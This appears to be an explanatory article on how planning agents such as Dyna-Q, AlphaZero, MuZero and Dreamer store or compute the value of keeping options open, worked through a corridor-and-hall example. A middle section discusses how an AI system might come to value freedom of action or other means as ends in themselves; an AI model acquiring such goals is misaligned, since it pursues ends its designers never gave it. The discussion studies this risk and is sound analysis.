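# Do agents that plan value open options without storing that value? Dyna, AlphaZero, MuZero and instrumental value

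## What is the value of keeping options open, and what does it mean to store it?

Option value is the gain from choosing after learning more rather than committing now. A refundable ticket has option value, as does a spare year before picking a degree. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s for decisions about land, and it applies equally well to an artificial agent that has to pick a direction before it knows which one will bring reward.

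An agent with a model of its surroundings can work out the value of keeping options open when it chooses, by looking ahead to what each move would leave it able to do. An agent without a model must rely on what it has already stored about the value of later choices, as a learned estimate or a habit. AlphaZero and MuZero, two well-known planning agents, do some of both. Dyna, an older design, uses its model between decisions to improve its stored estimates, and relies on those estimates when it chooses. Whether an agent stores this value or works it out also matters for AI safety. Freedom of action helps with almost any goal, and some researchers worry that a capable agent could start by valuing it as a means and end up valuing it for its own sake.

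### The economists' definition

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, traces the value of keeping options open to work published in 1974 by Arrow and Fisher, and separately by Henry, and illustrates it with a tract of land. The owner can preserve or develop the land in each of two periods, and development is irreversible. Nobody knows at the start which use will be more valuable in the second period, but the owner will find out between the two periods.

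An owner who counts on finding out takes the better use in each case that might arise, and then averages over the cases. A cruder method averages too early: it works out what each use would bring on average and takes the larger figure. (Fisher admits to having done cost-benefit analysis this way, along with generations of colleagues.) The option value is the difference between the two results, where E stands for the average over what the owner might learn:

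```
option value = E[ max(preserve, develop) ] − max( E[preserve], E[develop] )
```

This gain is never negative, because an owner who waits can always ignore the news and do what they would have done anyway. Fisher derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages of convex functions. The gain is zero if the owner learns nothing, if no news could change their mind, or if they are no longer free to act on what they learn. It does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

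### A corridor and a hall

Suppose an agent is at a fork. One path leads to a corridor with a certain reward of 0.6. The other leads to a hall with three doors, one hiding a reward of 1 and the other two hiding nothing. Before the agent reaches the hall, each door is equally likely to have the reward. When it arrives, it sees a sign showing which door does.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn from reward, has standard terms for describing this example. A *state* is a situation that the agent distinguishes from others. The states here are the fork, the corridor, and three versions of the hall, one for each thing the sign might show. An *action* is a move available in a state, such as opening a door. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after acting. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discount factor*,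 γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Here γ is 1, so delay doesn't reduce a reward.

The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. That leaves open how the agent will behave, and there are two usual ways of filling the gap. The *on-policy value* assumes that the agent goes on behaving as it does now. The *optimal value* assumes that it acts as well as possible from here on. Each satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

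```
on-policy:  v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)  Σ_s',r p(s',r|s,a) [ r + γ v_π(s') ]
optimal:    v_*(s) = max_a       Σ_s',r p(s',r|s,a) [ r + γ v_*(s') ]
```

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s',r|s,a) is the probability that this action leads to state s' with reward r. The equations differ only in how they combine the values of the actions. The on-policy equation averages them, weighted by π(a|s), while the optimal equation takes the largest.

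An agent that ignores the sign and picks doors at random gets the prize one time in three, so its on-policy value for the hall is 1/3. An agent that reads the sign always gets the prize, so the hall's optimal value is 1. The corridor is worth 0.6, so an agent at the fork would choose the corridor if it used the on-policy value and the hall if it used the optimal value.

The option value is how much more the sign reader can expect than an agent that has to name its door before going in. The sign reader can expect 1, which is the expected maximum. The other agent can expect 1/3 whichever door it names, so the maximum expectation is 1/3. The option value is therefore 1 − 1/3, or 2/3.

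The random picker and an agent that commits in advance have the same expected reward, 1/3, only because each door is equally likely to hide the prize. Suppose instead that one door hid the prize half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. An agent that committed in advance would choose the likeliest door and expect 1/2, so the option value would fall to 1/2, while the random picker would still expect 1/3. The loss from behaving badly in the hall is therefore a separate quantity from the sign's value to an agent that decides well.

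Economists also disagree about which difference to call option value. Dixit and Pindyck popularised a version from finance for investment decisions, and Fisher argued that it is formally the same as the environmental one. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) builds on a 2005 correction by Mensink and Requate to show that the two differ. The environmental measure is the value the news adds if the agent waits. In the example, waiting means entering the hall, so the answer is 2/3. The Dixit–Pindyck measure is the value of the best overall plan with the news minus the value of the best overall plan without it. The best plan is the corridor without the sign, at 0.6, and the hall with it, at 1, so the gain is only 0.4. If the corridor paid 1.2, the Dixit–Pindyck figure would be zero, because the agent should take the corridor with or without the sign, but the sign would still be worth 2/3 to an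 agent already in the hall. Fisher's proof cancels terms that cancel only when waiting is the better first move with or without the news. "Option value" below means the environmental measure, 2/3, although an agent at the fork stands to gain only 0.4 from the sign.

### How a learner gets stuck in the corridor

Suppose a learner begins by acting at random everywhere and keeps a running average of the reward that follows each turn at the fork. The averages settle near 0.6 for the corridor and 1/3 for the hall. The learner then starts always taking the turn with the higher average, so it never enters the hall again. Because it gets no more practice with the doors, it would still choose among them at random, and 1/3 remains a correct estimate of the reward it would get in the hall.

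A learner that keeps a separate figure for each door under each sign could choose perfectly if someone set it down in the hall, because it learned from random wandering that the door shown on the sign gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. But its figure for *entering* the hall dates from when it chose doors at random, and that figure changes only when the learner goes in again, which it has stopped doing.

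The learner can get unstuck by exploring. If it follows the sign with probability p and guesses otherwise, the hall is worth 1/3 + 2p/3, which exceeds the corridor's 0.6 once p is above 0.4. If it has found the right door for two of the three signs and still guesses under the third, the hall is worth 7/9, also more than the corridor. A learner that occasionally turns at random at the fork will eventually learn to prefer the hall, but its estimate at the fork improves only as fast as those rare visits to the hall correct it. Getting stuck is therefore a risk, but not inevitable, when an agent learns about its own behaviour while acting on what it has learned.

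Averaging over what an agent will actually do can be useful. An agent that will follow the sign less than 40% of the time is better off in the corridor, and the optimal value of the hall would mislead it. A standard textbook gridworld provides another example. The shortest path to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff, a fall gives a reward of −100, and the agent makes a random move one time in ten. A learner that estimates optimal values learns to take the path along the edge and occasionally falls off. A learner that estimates on-policy values accounts for its random moves, takes a path farther from the edge, and collects more reward during training.

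### Three distinctions that often run together

The contrast between planners and model-free learners (agents that learn values or a policy without predicting what their actions lead to) does not settle whether an agent takes option value into account, because the contrast combines three separate questions. These are whether the agent averages over its later actions or takes the maximum, whether it reads a stored value or computes it afresh, and whether that value comes from rewards the agent has received or from a model that predicts them.

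Q-learning, one of the oldest and most widely taught algorithms in the field, shows why these need separating. It stores a number Q(s,a) for each action in each state, and after every step it nudges that number by a fraction α of the error:

```
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a' Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]
```

Q-learning uses no model. It needs only the state the agent was in, the action it took, the reward it received and the state it reached. But its update uses the maximum of the estimates for the actions available in that next state. Suppose α is 1/2, all estimates start at 0, and the agent wanders into the hall, sees the sign on door 2, opens that door and gets the prize. Its estimate for door 2 under that sign rises to 0.5. The next time it enters the hall and sees the same sign, its estimate for entering the hall moves towards 0.5, even if it then opens door 1 and finds nothing. Sarsa, a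 related method that uses the action the agent takes next, would have moved the estimate towards the value of door 1, which is 0. After enough random wandering, with a small α, Q-learning's estimate for the hall settles near 1 and Sarsa's near 1/3, from the same experience.

So a model-free learner can store option value, and an agent that plans with a perfect model at every step can still miss it altogether. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) makes this easy to see by distinguishing two kinds of planning. Decision-time planning runs the model forward from the current state to choose one action, then usually discards the resulting values. Background planning uses the model between decisions to keep improving a stored estimate, which the agent looks up when it has to act.

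Some decision-time planning methods search over later actions, while others only simulate what would happen if the agent followed a fixed policy after its next move. These simulations are called rollouts. At the fork, an agent whose fixed policy picks doors at random will find the prize in one third of its simulations of the hall, and so will wrongly choose the corridor. It makes this error even though it plans afresh with a perfect model, because it averages over the doors instead of taking the maximum.

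The table lists the value each kind of agent would assign to the hall while standing at the fork, if it has explored at random for long enough, its policy still picks doors at random, and any model it has is accurate.

| Method | Later actions | Value kept or recomputed | Source of the value | Figure for the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | average | stored | experience | 1/3 |
| Q-learning | maximum | stored | experience | 1 |
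| Background planning with Q-learning updates | maximum | stored | experience and model | 1 |
| Rollouts of the present policy | average | recomputed | model | 1/3 |
| Exhaustive search | maximum | recomputed | model | 1 |

The answer depends only on the column on later actions. The other two columns matter mainly for how much computation is needed and how quickly the figure changes when the environment changes.

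Taking the maximum adds no option value if the agent at the fork does not tell the signs apart. If it treats the hall as a single state, each door yields an average reward of 1/3, so the maximum over the three doors is also 1/3. The equation then gives the maximum of the expected rewards, when the agent needed the expected value of the maximum reward. Part of the option value therefore depends on how the agent describes the hall, before any learning or planning starts. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues more broadly that an agent's values show up in the numbers it attaches to outcomes and, for people and other limited creatures, also in which outcomes it distinguishes. Aronowitz's example is Masha, who has given up religious observance but still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?"

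An agent *stores* option value when something like the 1 for the hall is already in a table or a network before the agent reaches the fork. Looking it up takes almost no computation, but the entry doesn't record why the hall is worth 1. A room that simply gave a reward of 1 would have the same entry as a room with three doors and a helpful sign. If somebody paints over the sign, the entry stays at 1 until enough bad visits have lowered it. An agent that searches afresh will value the hall at 1/3 at its next decision, provided that its model includes the change. If the model still has the old sign, the fresh calculation will be as wrong as the stored value.

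### Means and ends

The agent gets no reward for being in the hall. The hall is valuable only because of what the agent can do next. Philosophers call this *instrumental value*, the value something has as a means. *Terminal value* is the value something has as an end in itself. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. You want your car keys because you want to drive to a shop that has chocolate. If the radio then reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, you no longer want the keys for the trip, and you don't have to unlearn a liking for them first.

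In Yudkowsky's account of a simple decision system, terminal values are in the function that scores outcomes, while instrumental values come from the agent's beliefs about what leads to what and change when those beliefs change. An ideal reasoner would not need to store instrumental values. Storing them saves computation, since remembering that keys are useful is quicker than deriving it every morning. Yudkowsky calls instrumental values a leaky abstraction, a programmers' term for a shortcut that sometimes fails. When it fails, the agent should discard the stored value and compute the real one.

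Aronowitz notes that in reinforcement learning, reward corresponds loosely to intrinsic value and Q-values to instrumental value. For example, ordering an ice cream has a high Q-value but no reward of its own, because the pleasure comes with eating it. The match is inexact because a Q-value also includes any immediate reward from the action, but it is close enough for the hall example.

*Terminalization* happens when something valued as a means comes to be valued for itself. A familiar example is a person who saves for retirement and keeps hoarding money long after they have enough. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this process intrinsification and suggests that AI systems could undergo it. Some conditions will keep occurring when a system achieves its goals, and the system might come to pursue those conditions for their own sake. The argument relies on a parallel between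 reinforcement learning and the way people learn from pleasure and pain, so it gives a reason to look for the effect but little evidence that it happens.

Evolution is another common illustration, but a loose one, because terminalization in the sense used here happens inside one agent, over its own history. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* points out that survival, friendship and status helped our ancestors to leave descendants, and that people now want these things without caring about genetic fitness. But selection shaped these desires in the species, and each person started out with them. No individual first wanted friendship as a means to fitness and then forgot the reason.

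An agent that treats a means as an end, even slightly, can do very badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in a common state, which gives a reward of 0 and which it can leave only rarely. It then reaches an instrumental state, which gives −1 per step, and from there it can move to a terminal state, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states. But if the reward is changed so that the instrumental state gives M/20, the agent does better under the altered reward by staying there for good, because the terminal state is so hard to revisit. Under the true reward it then earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. In the hall, an agent making the same mistake would stay where it has three options and never open a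 door.

Marklund and colleagues, however, trace the confusion to how the reward function is learned. It arises when people's choices reflect what they expect later and a learning method mistakes that for what they enjoy now. The example shows how harmful the confusion can be, but not whether an agent with a correct reward function would develop it on its own.

Where the agent keeps the value might matter here. A stored table lists the hall's value of 1 alongside the values of things that give reward directly, in the same units, and the agent chooses by comparing them. If the prize disappeared, an agent relying on that entry would keep seeking out the hall for a while, as if it valued the hall for its own sake. But the outdated estimate would not yet be a terminal value, because further visits would bring no reward and ordinary learning would lower it. The hall would become a terminal value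 only if the agent's attachment to it survived that correction, either because learning had stopped or because the agent had come to represent being in the hall as one of its goals.

An agent that recomputes the hall's value at every decision seems safer in this respect, because it stores no value for the hall that could persist after the reasons for it are gone. This is fully true only if the agent searches all the way to the rewards. AlphaZero and MuZero usually stop well short of them and use a stored estimate where the search ends.

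## What do Dyna, AlphaZero and MuZero compute, and what do they store?

Dyna-Q, the best-known version of Dyna, stores the results of its planning in a table. AlphaZero and MuZero search before every move, but they also train their networks on the search results, so a later search starts with a network that already stores part of what earlier searches computed.

### Dyna-Q plans between decisions

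Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, described a program that learns by trial and error, builds a model of the world from the same experience, and plans with that model while it is still learning. Dyna-Q is the version that uses Q-learning. It has two tables. One contains the estimate Q(s,a) for each action in each state. The other is the model, which records what followed when the agent took that action there. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the loop:

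1. In the current state, take the action with the highest stored estimate, or occasionally a random one.
2. Apply the Q-learning update, using the reward and the next state that follow.
3. Record that reward and next state in the model.
4. Repeat n times: pick at random a state the agent has visited and an action it has tried there, look up the result in the model, and apply the Q-learning update again.

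Step 4 is the planning. It uses the same maximizing update as step 2. With n at 0, the program is ordinary Q-learning.

Sutton and Barto compare different values of n, the number of simulated updates per real step, in a maze with 47 squares where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The first trip took about 1,700 steps whatever n was, because every estimate is zero until the agent finds the goal. After that, the agent without planning needed about 25 trips to get close to the best performance, while the agent with n = 5 needed about five and the agent with n = 50 needed three. Ordinary Q-learning extends the known part of the route by one square per trip. Dyna-Q's simulated steps carry the reward back across the maze while the agent is still wandering near the start on its second trip.

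Each simulated step looks only one move ahead. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton calls this relaxation planning and says that many such shallow searches eventually give the same result as one arbitrarily deep search.

This kind of planning can help the learner that got stuck in the corridor with an outdated estimate of 1/3 for entering the hall. If the learner knows the right door under every sign, Dyna-Q can correct the estimate without going back, by simulating entry to the hall from its model. With α at 1/2, one simulated entry moves the estimate halfway from 1/3 to 1. The new estimate, 2/3, is higher than the corridor's 0.6, so the learner will turn towards the hall the next time it reaches the fork.

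The simplest model assumes that an action always has the same result, so it would store only the last sign the agent saw. If the agent had learned the right door for that sign only, planning would push the hall's value up to 1. The agent would actually collect 5/9 on average, because it would still guess under the other two signs. *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2008) describes Dyna-Q with a fuller model that stores every transition and samples each in proportion to how often it occurred. This version averages over the signs correctly.

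Dyna-Q does no planning between perception and action. Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) calls this execution "fully reactive". So Dyna-Q stores option value, and its entry for the hall is only as current as the last update to that entry.

Dyna-Q picks the steps to simulate at random, and most of them change nothing, so updates can take a long time to reach an entry in a large maze. A refinement called prioritized sweeping keeps a queue of the entries that would change most and works backwards from them. Sutton and Barto report that it often finds the best route five to ten times faster.

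The table can also contain more than expected reward. In a variant called Dyna-Q+, Sutton adds a bonus to the reward for each action, which grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried that action. Planning carries the bonus back to earlier states, so the agent starts to favor a route to a door it hasn't tried recently several moves before it gets there. When nothing has changed, the agent wastes some visits.

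Other versions of Dyna don't take the maximum. Sutton's Dyna-AHC keeps a separate policy and stores the values of that current policy, which approach the optimal values only as the policy improves. Dyna-AHC also learns from simulated steps, but it would store 1/3 if its policy still guessed in the hall.

When a planner updates its stored values from simulated experience, the model's errors affect those values too. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) reports that background planning with a learned model often does worse than model-free learning, mainly because learned models are inaccurate and generate states that could never occur. Alver and Precup saw a similar effect in small gridworlds when they used neural networks instead of tables. Their background planner learned more slowly when it trained on both real and simulated experience, and sometimes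 failed to reach a good policy when it trained on simulated experience alone. Their decision-time planner avoided this problem because it updated its stored values only from real experience.

### Dyna-2 keeps a separate memory for the current game

Dyna-2 keeps the results of planning apart from the results of experience. Silver, Sutton and Müller tried it on 9 by 9 Go. Their program describes a position by the patterns of stones it contains, out of nearly a million patterns no larger than 3 by 3. Each pattern has two weights, one permanent and one temporary. To value a move, the program adds up both weights for every pattern present after the move.

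The permanent weights change only with real experience, which in these experiments meant 100,000 games the program had played against itself beforehand. Before each move, the program simulates games from the current position and adjusts the temporary weights to correct the permanent weights' estimates. It clears the temporary weights only at the start of each new game, so what it learns while planning one move is still available for the next.

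For example, Go players normally consider the empty triangle a bad shape, and the permanent weights can capture that rule. In a position where the shape is good, the simulated games can raise its temporary weight enough to override the rule. With permanent weights alone, the program won 5% of its games against GnuGo, a standard opponent. With both kinds, it did significantly better than UCT, the search method behind the strongest 9-by-9 Go programs at the time.

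The update for the permanent weights uses only permanent estimates, so a search can affect them only indirectly, by changing which moves the agent makes and learns from. Both sets of weights are updated with Sarsa, whereas Dyna-Q uses a maximizing update. An agent like this could work out the value of the hall again in every game, but it would lose the result before the next one.

### AlphaZero trains its network on its own searches

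AlphaZero keeps results from its searches in a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the program, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions and shogi about 10⁷¹, too many to store in a table like Dyna-Q's. Given a position, the network outputs a policy prior, which is a probability for each move, and the critic's estimate v of how the game will end, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

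AlphaZero also has the exact rules of the game. During a search, the rules determine which moves are legal, what position each move leads to, and when the game is over. The search consists of many simulations, 800 per move during training, which together build a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation has three stages:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves down the tree. At each position, favour a move that has a high average value so far, a high prior and few visits.
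2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, stop and run the network on it. This position is the leaf.
3. Include the leaf's value v in the running average of every move along the path, counted from the point of view of the player who made the move.

If a simulation reaches the end of the game, AlphaZero uses the real result in place of v. Most simulations stop much earlier, and anything beyond the leaf affects the search only through v. If a move keeps open several plans that would pay off only after the leaf, the search counts their value only if v already includes it.

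When the simulations are finished, AlphaZero chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. It can take the most visited move or choose at random in proportion to the visits. It then saves the share of visits that each move received and uses it as training data. The network's training minimizes this loss:

```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²
```

Here z is the final result of the game, π(a) is the share of search visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's prior for that move. The first term moves the critic's estimates towards the results of games, and the second moves the prior towards the visit shares. The third discourages large network weights, θ. If a move had a prior of 10% but received 70% of the visits, training raises its prior towards 70%, and the next search from a similar position starts out favouring that move.

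The critic learns from the results of self-play games, in which search chose the moves for both sides. It is not trained on the values inside the search tree. Suppose that, out of 100 games from similar positions, the side to move won 70, drew 20 and lost 10. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average result, 0.6. A perfect player might be able to force a win from all of those positions, but 0.6 would still be the right estimate of AlphaZero's own average result from them.

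AlphaZero's critic therefore stores an on-policy value, with the search included in the policy. A position with many good plans gets a high value only if AlphaZero's own games from such positions tend to go well. As the search and the network improve, the results of self-play change, and so does the critic's target.

AlphaZero's strength depends heavily on its stored network. It searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the champion program it played, searched 70 million. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network, which focuses the search on the most promising lines.

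### MuZero searches with a model it has learned

MuZero does without the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a learned model, so that the same kind of search could also play Atari video games. MuZero has three learned functions:

```
representation:  s⁰ = h(past observations)
dynamics:        rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
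prediction:      pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)
```

The representation function h turns the recent screens or board positions into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f has the same role as AlphaZero's network, and produces a prior and a value for each hidden state.

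A hidden state only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and the agent's policy, so it doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. The dynamics function is deterministic and predicts exactly one next state for each action. If an agent like this imagined entering the hall, one hidden state would have to represent all three signs, and the search could not plan a different door for each.

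The search itself works much as in AlphaZero. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the current position, because it has no rules to consult further down the tree. It also doesn't stop a simulation when the game ends. Training teaches the model to treat the end of a game as a state that never changes. At each step down the tree, MuZero picks the action with the highest score:

```
score(a) = Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))
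                  · [ c₁ + log( (Σ_b N(s,b) + c₂ + 1) / c₂ ) ]
```

Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations that have taken action a from state s. MuZero rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. P(s,a) is the prior and N(s,a) is the number of visits. The constants c₁ and c₂ are 1.25 and 19,652, so in a short search the expression in square brackets stays close to 1.25. An action's score rises when the search visits other actions from the same state, and falls when the search visits the action itself, unless its average value improves.

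Suppose the agent is in the hall and the sign shows door 2. The model is accurate, the prior is 1/3 for each door, and the search breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered door. This example leaves out the random noise that training adds to the prior. The first simulation opens door 1, which is empty. The second opens door 2, which has the prize, so the next six open door 2 as well. The score of door 3 rises until the ninth simulation opens it. After 50 simulations, the number MuZero uses in Atari, door 2 has 46 visits and each of the others has two.

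The search produces visit shares (92% for door 2 and 4% for each of the others) and the average value over all the simulations (46/50, or 0.92). The average is lower than the optimal value of 1 because it includes the four simulations that opened wrong doors.

During training in Atari, MuZero picks its real action at random, with probabilities based on the visit counts. For the first half of training, each action's probability is its share of the visits, so in the hall MuZero would open a wrong door 8% of the time. It then favors the most visited actions more strongly, in stages. By the last quarter of training, it raises each count to the fourth power before calculating the shares, which reduces the chance of a wrong door to about one in 140,000.

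### How search results get back into MuZero's critic and policy

To train the network, MuZero takes a stretch of play from its memory. It runs h on the observations at the start, and then applies g to the next five actions that the agent really took. At the start and after each action, it compares its predictions with what it recorded. The loss adds up three kinds of error, together with the same penalty on large weights that AlphaZero has:

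```
loss = Σ_k [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²
```

The target for the reward is the reward the agent received. For the policy, it is the visit shares from the search that the agent ran at that point. In Atari, the target for the value combines real rewards with the result of a later search:

```
z_t = u_(t+1) + γ u_(t+2) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ u_(t+n) + γⁿ ν_(t+n)
```

Here u is a real reward, n is 10, and ν is the average value that the agent's search produced ten steps later. The discount factor is 0.997, so ν keeps about 97% of its weight. If the agent scores nothing during the ten steps, the whole target comes from that later search, which averaged the critic's estimates at its leaves. The critic then learns partly from its own output, improved by ten real steps and a search. In board games, MuZero uses the final result as the target, as AlphaZero does.

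In the hall, the episode ends as soon as the agent opens a door, so the critic's target is the reward. With the visit counts above, the agent would find the prize 92% of the time early in training, and the critic's value for the hall would move towards 0.92. But training also raises the prior for door 2 from 1/3 towards 0.92. The next search runs fewer simulations on the wrong doors, so the agent finds the prize more often and the critic's average target rises.

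*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes this loop as a form of approximate policy iteration. The search improves on the current policy, training stores the improvement, and the next search starts from the improved policy. The paper's experiments suggest that planning helps MuZero mostly by improving the policy during training, and less by choosing actions afterwards.

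The critic is trained to predict the value of the agent's own search-guided behaviour, and the loss doesn't require that behaviour to be optimal. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this family of search methods converges on the optimal policy in single-agent problems as the number of simulations grows without limit. That result doesn't cover a search of 50 simulations through a learned model, with the critic's estimates at the leaves. If the agent habitually wastes some of its options, a well-trained critic will value a state with many options lower than it would if the agent used them well.

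### Reanalyse, Dreamer and more recent systems

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze also plans between decisions. It reruns the search on old games in its memory, using the latest network. The new visit shares serve as the policy target in 80% of training updates. The agent can therefore improve its policy for a situation it met long ago without returning to it, much as Dyna-Q does. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it 200 million frames of experience in each of 57 Atari games. Its median score was 731% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%, compared with 431% for the best earlier model-free agent with the same amount of experience.

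Reanalyse trains the critic on a target made up of five recorded rewards followed by an estimate from a recent copy of the network, not on the new search values. The rewards come from what the agent did at the time, so if it opened the wrong door in an old game, the critic's target for that visit is still 0, even if the new search finds the right door at once.

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, is closer to the original Dyna. The article *Dyna* lists it among Dyna's modern successors and says that it trains its policy entirely on imagined trajectories. Dreamer starts from situations in its memory and uses a learned model to simulate what would happen if it followed its current policy. The critic learns to predict the reward in these imagined trajectories, and the policy shifts towards actions that lead to more of it. Dreamer acts by running the policy, without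 search.

In this respect Dreamer resembles Dyna-AHC more than Dyna-Q, because its critic averages over the actions its policy takes. In the hall, its estimate would start near 1/3 and rise as the policy learned to follow the sign. Dreamer's model can also generate different results for the same action, so it could represent the three signs separately, which MuZero's deterministic model cannot. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising inside a model learned from recorded play, without practising in the game itself.

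Other recent systems still search at decision time. TD-MPC, from 2022, plans a few steps ahead in a learned hidden space and uses a stored value for the steps beyond that. AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, applies AlphaZero's combination of network and tree search to mathematical proofs. For the hardest problems, it generates many variants of the problem and trains on them before it finds a proof. This adapts the network to that problem, similar to how Dyna-2's temporary weights adapt to a particular game.

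The table compares how the main systems treat later actions, when they plan and where they keep the results.

| System | Treatment of later actions | When it plans | Where it keeps the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q | takes the maximum of the stored values in the next state | between decisions | table of action values |
| Dyna-2 | follows the agent's own next move | before each move | temporary weights, cleared at the start of each game |
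| AlphaZero | averages over simulations, which favour the better moves | before each move | visit shares train the policy; results of self-play train the critic |
| MuZero in Atari | averages over simulations, which favour the better moves | before each move | visit shares train the policy; real rewards and later search values train the critic |
| MuZero with Reanalyse | averages over simulations, which favour the better moves | before each move, and again later on old games | new visit shares train the policy; recorded rewards and a network estimate train the critic |
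| Dreamer | averages over the current policy's actions | between decisions | policy and critic networks |

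## How much option value can a limited search recover?

An agent that reads the sign before choosing a door can expect 1 from the hall, while an agent that must choose in advance can expect 1/3. Even with an accurate model of the hall, a search from the fork may recover all, part or none of this difference. The result depends on whether the search chooses a door only after the sign is read, how it combines the doors' values, and whether it looks far enough ahead to reach the doors.

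### Plans that can't wait for the sign

Some planners score whole sequences of actions. *Random shooting* draws many sequences at random, runs each one through the model and keeps the best. The *cross-entropy method* does this in rounds, drawing each new batch from a distribution fitted to the highest-scoring sequences of the previous round, so the samples gather around good plans.

At the fork, every sequence that leads into the hall has to name a door, such as "enter, then open door 2". Averaged over the three signs, that sequence finds the prize one time in three, and so do the other two. The planner therefore values the hall at 1/3 and takes the corridor. More samples make no difference, because no fixed sequence means "open the door that the sign shows". The planner has computed the maximum expectation instead of the expected maximum. (If it scored each sequence on a single imagined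 visit, some would score 1 by luck, but they would do so in a hall without a sign too.)

Planners of this kind usually carry out only the first action and then plan again, which engineers call *model predictive control*. An agent that replans will see the sign once it is in the hall, and will open the right door every time. The hall is therefore worth 1 to this agent, but the agent still turns away from it at the fork because its plans don't account for the replanning it will do later. It would enter the hall only if the corridor's reward were less than 1/3.

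*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) uses an example very similar to this one. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. Hugging the teddy bear gives 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. A plan to visit and hug whichever bear appears is worth 0.25. A plan to visit and look at the bear before deciding is worth 0.5, so being able to look is worth 0.25. Control theorists call the first kind of plan *open-loop* and the second *closed-loop*. Both planners should stay at home here, but if the reward for staying were 0.4, only the closed-loop planner would correctly choose the forest.

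### One imagined future for each action

Although MuZero searches a tree, it can't plan to choose a door based on the sign. Its deterministic model predicts one hall for all three signs, so each branch below that hall is again a fixed sequence of actions.

The model can predict only one reward for each door in that imagined hall, and the prediction depends on how the agent behaved when it collected its training data. If the agent opened doors at random, each door had the prize a third of the time, and the search values the hall at 1/3, as random shooting does. If the agent always followed the sign, it found the prize every time it opened a door, so the model predicts 1 for each door. The search then values the hall at 1, which is correct, but only because the model has wrongly learned that the prize is behind whichever door the agent picks.

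The forest example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent has mostly hugged teddy bears and run from grizzlies. A model trained on the actions but not the bears will learn that "visit, then hug" brings a reward close to 1. Rezende and colleagues point out that an agent planning with this model will leave home for the forest, giving up a reward of 0.6 for an average of at most 0.5. They attribute the error to confounding, because the bear influenced both the action and the reward but was left out of the model. A medical model could similarly learn that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

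MuZero's critic can also supply a value for the hall. It learns from what happened after real visits, when the agent could see the sign, so its estimate for the imagined hall can include the option value that the model cannot represent. A short search that stops in the hall uses this estimate. A longer search continues to the doors and gradually replaces the critic's estimate with the model's predictions, so extra simulations can make the hall's estimated value less accurate.

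More simulations made one MuZero agent worse at chess in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021). The agent saw only its own moves and the positions in which it had to move, so the opponent's replies became part of an unpredictable environment. It also played considerably worse than a version that planned over both players' moves. Both were trained on about 3.5 million recorded games. Ozair and colleagues attribute this to the agent's model, which doesn't account for the range of replies the opponent might make.

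They then gave the agent a model with several possible outcomes for each move and let the search branch over them. This restored its play to the level of the version that planned over both players' moves, but only when the search assumed the worst outcome for the agent. The agent played worse when the search averaged over outcomes, which is the correct method when chance determines the outcome. The recorded games came from players of very mixed ability, so their average reply was a poor predictor of how Stockfish, the program the agent had to play, would reply.

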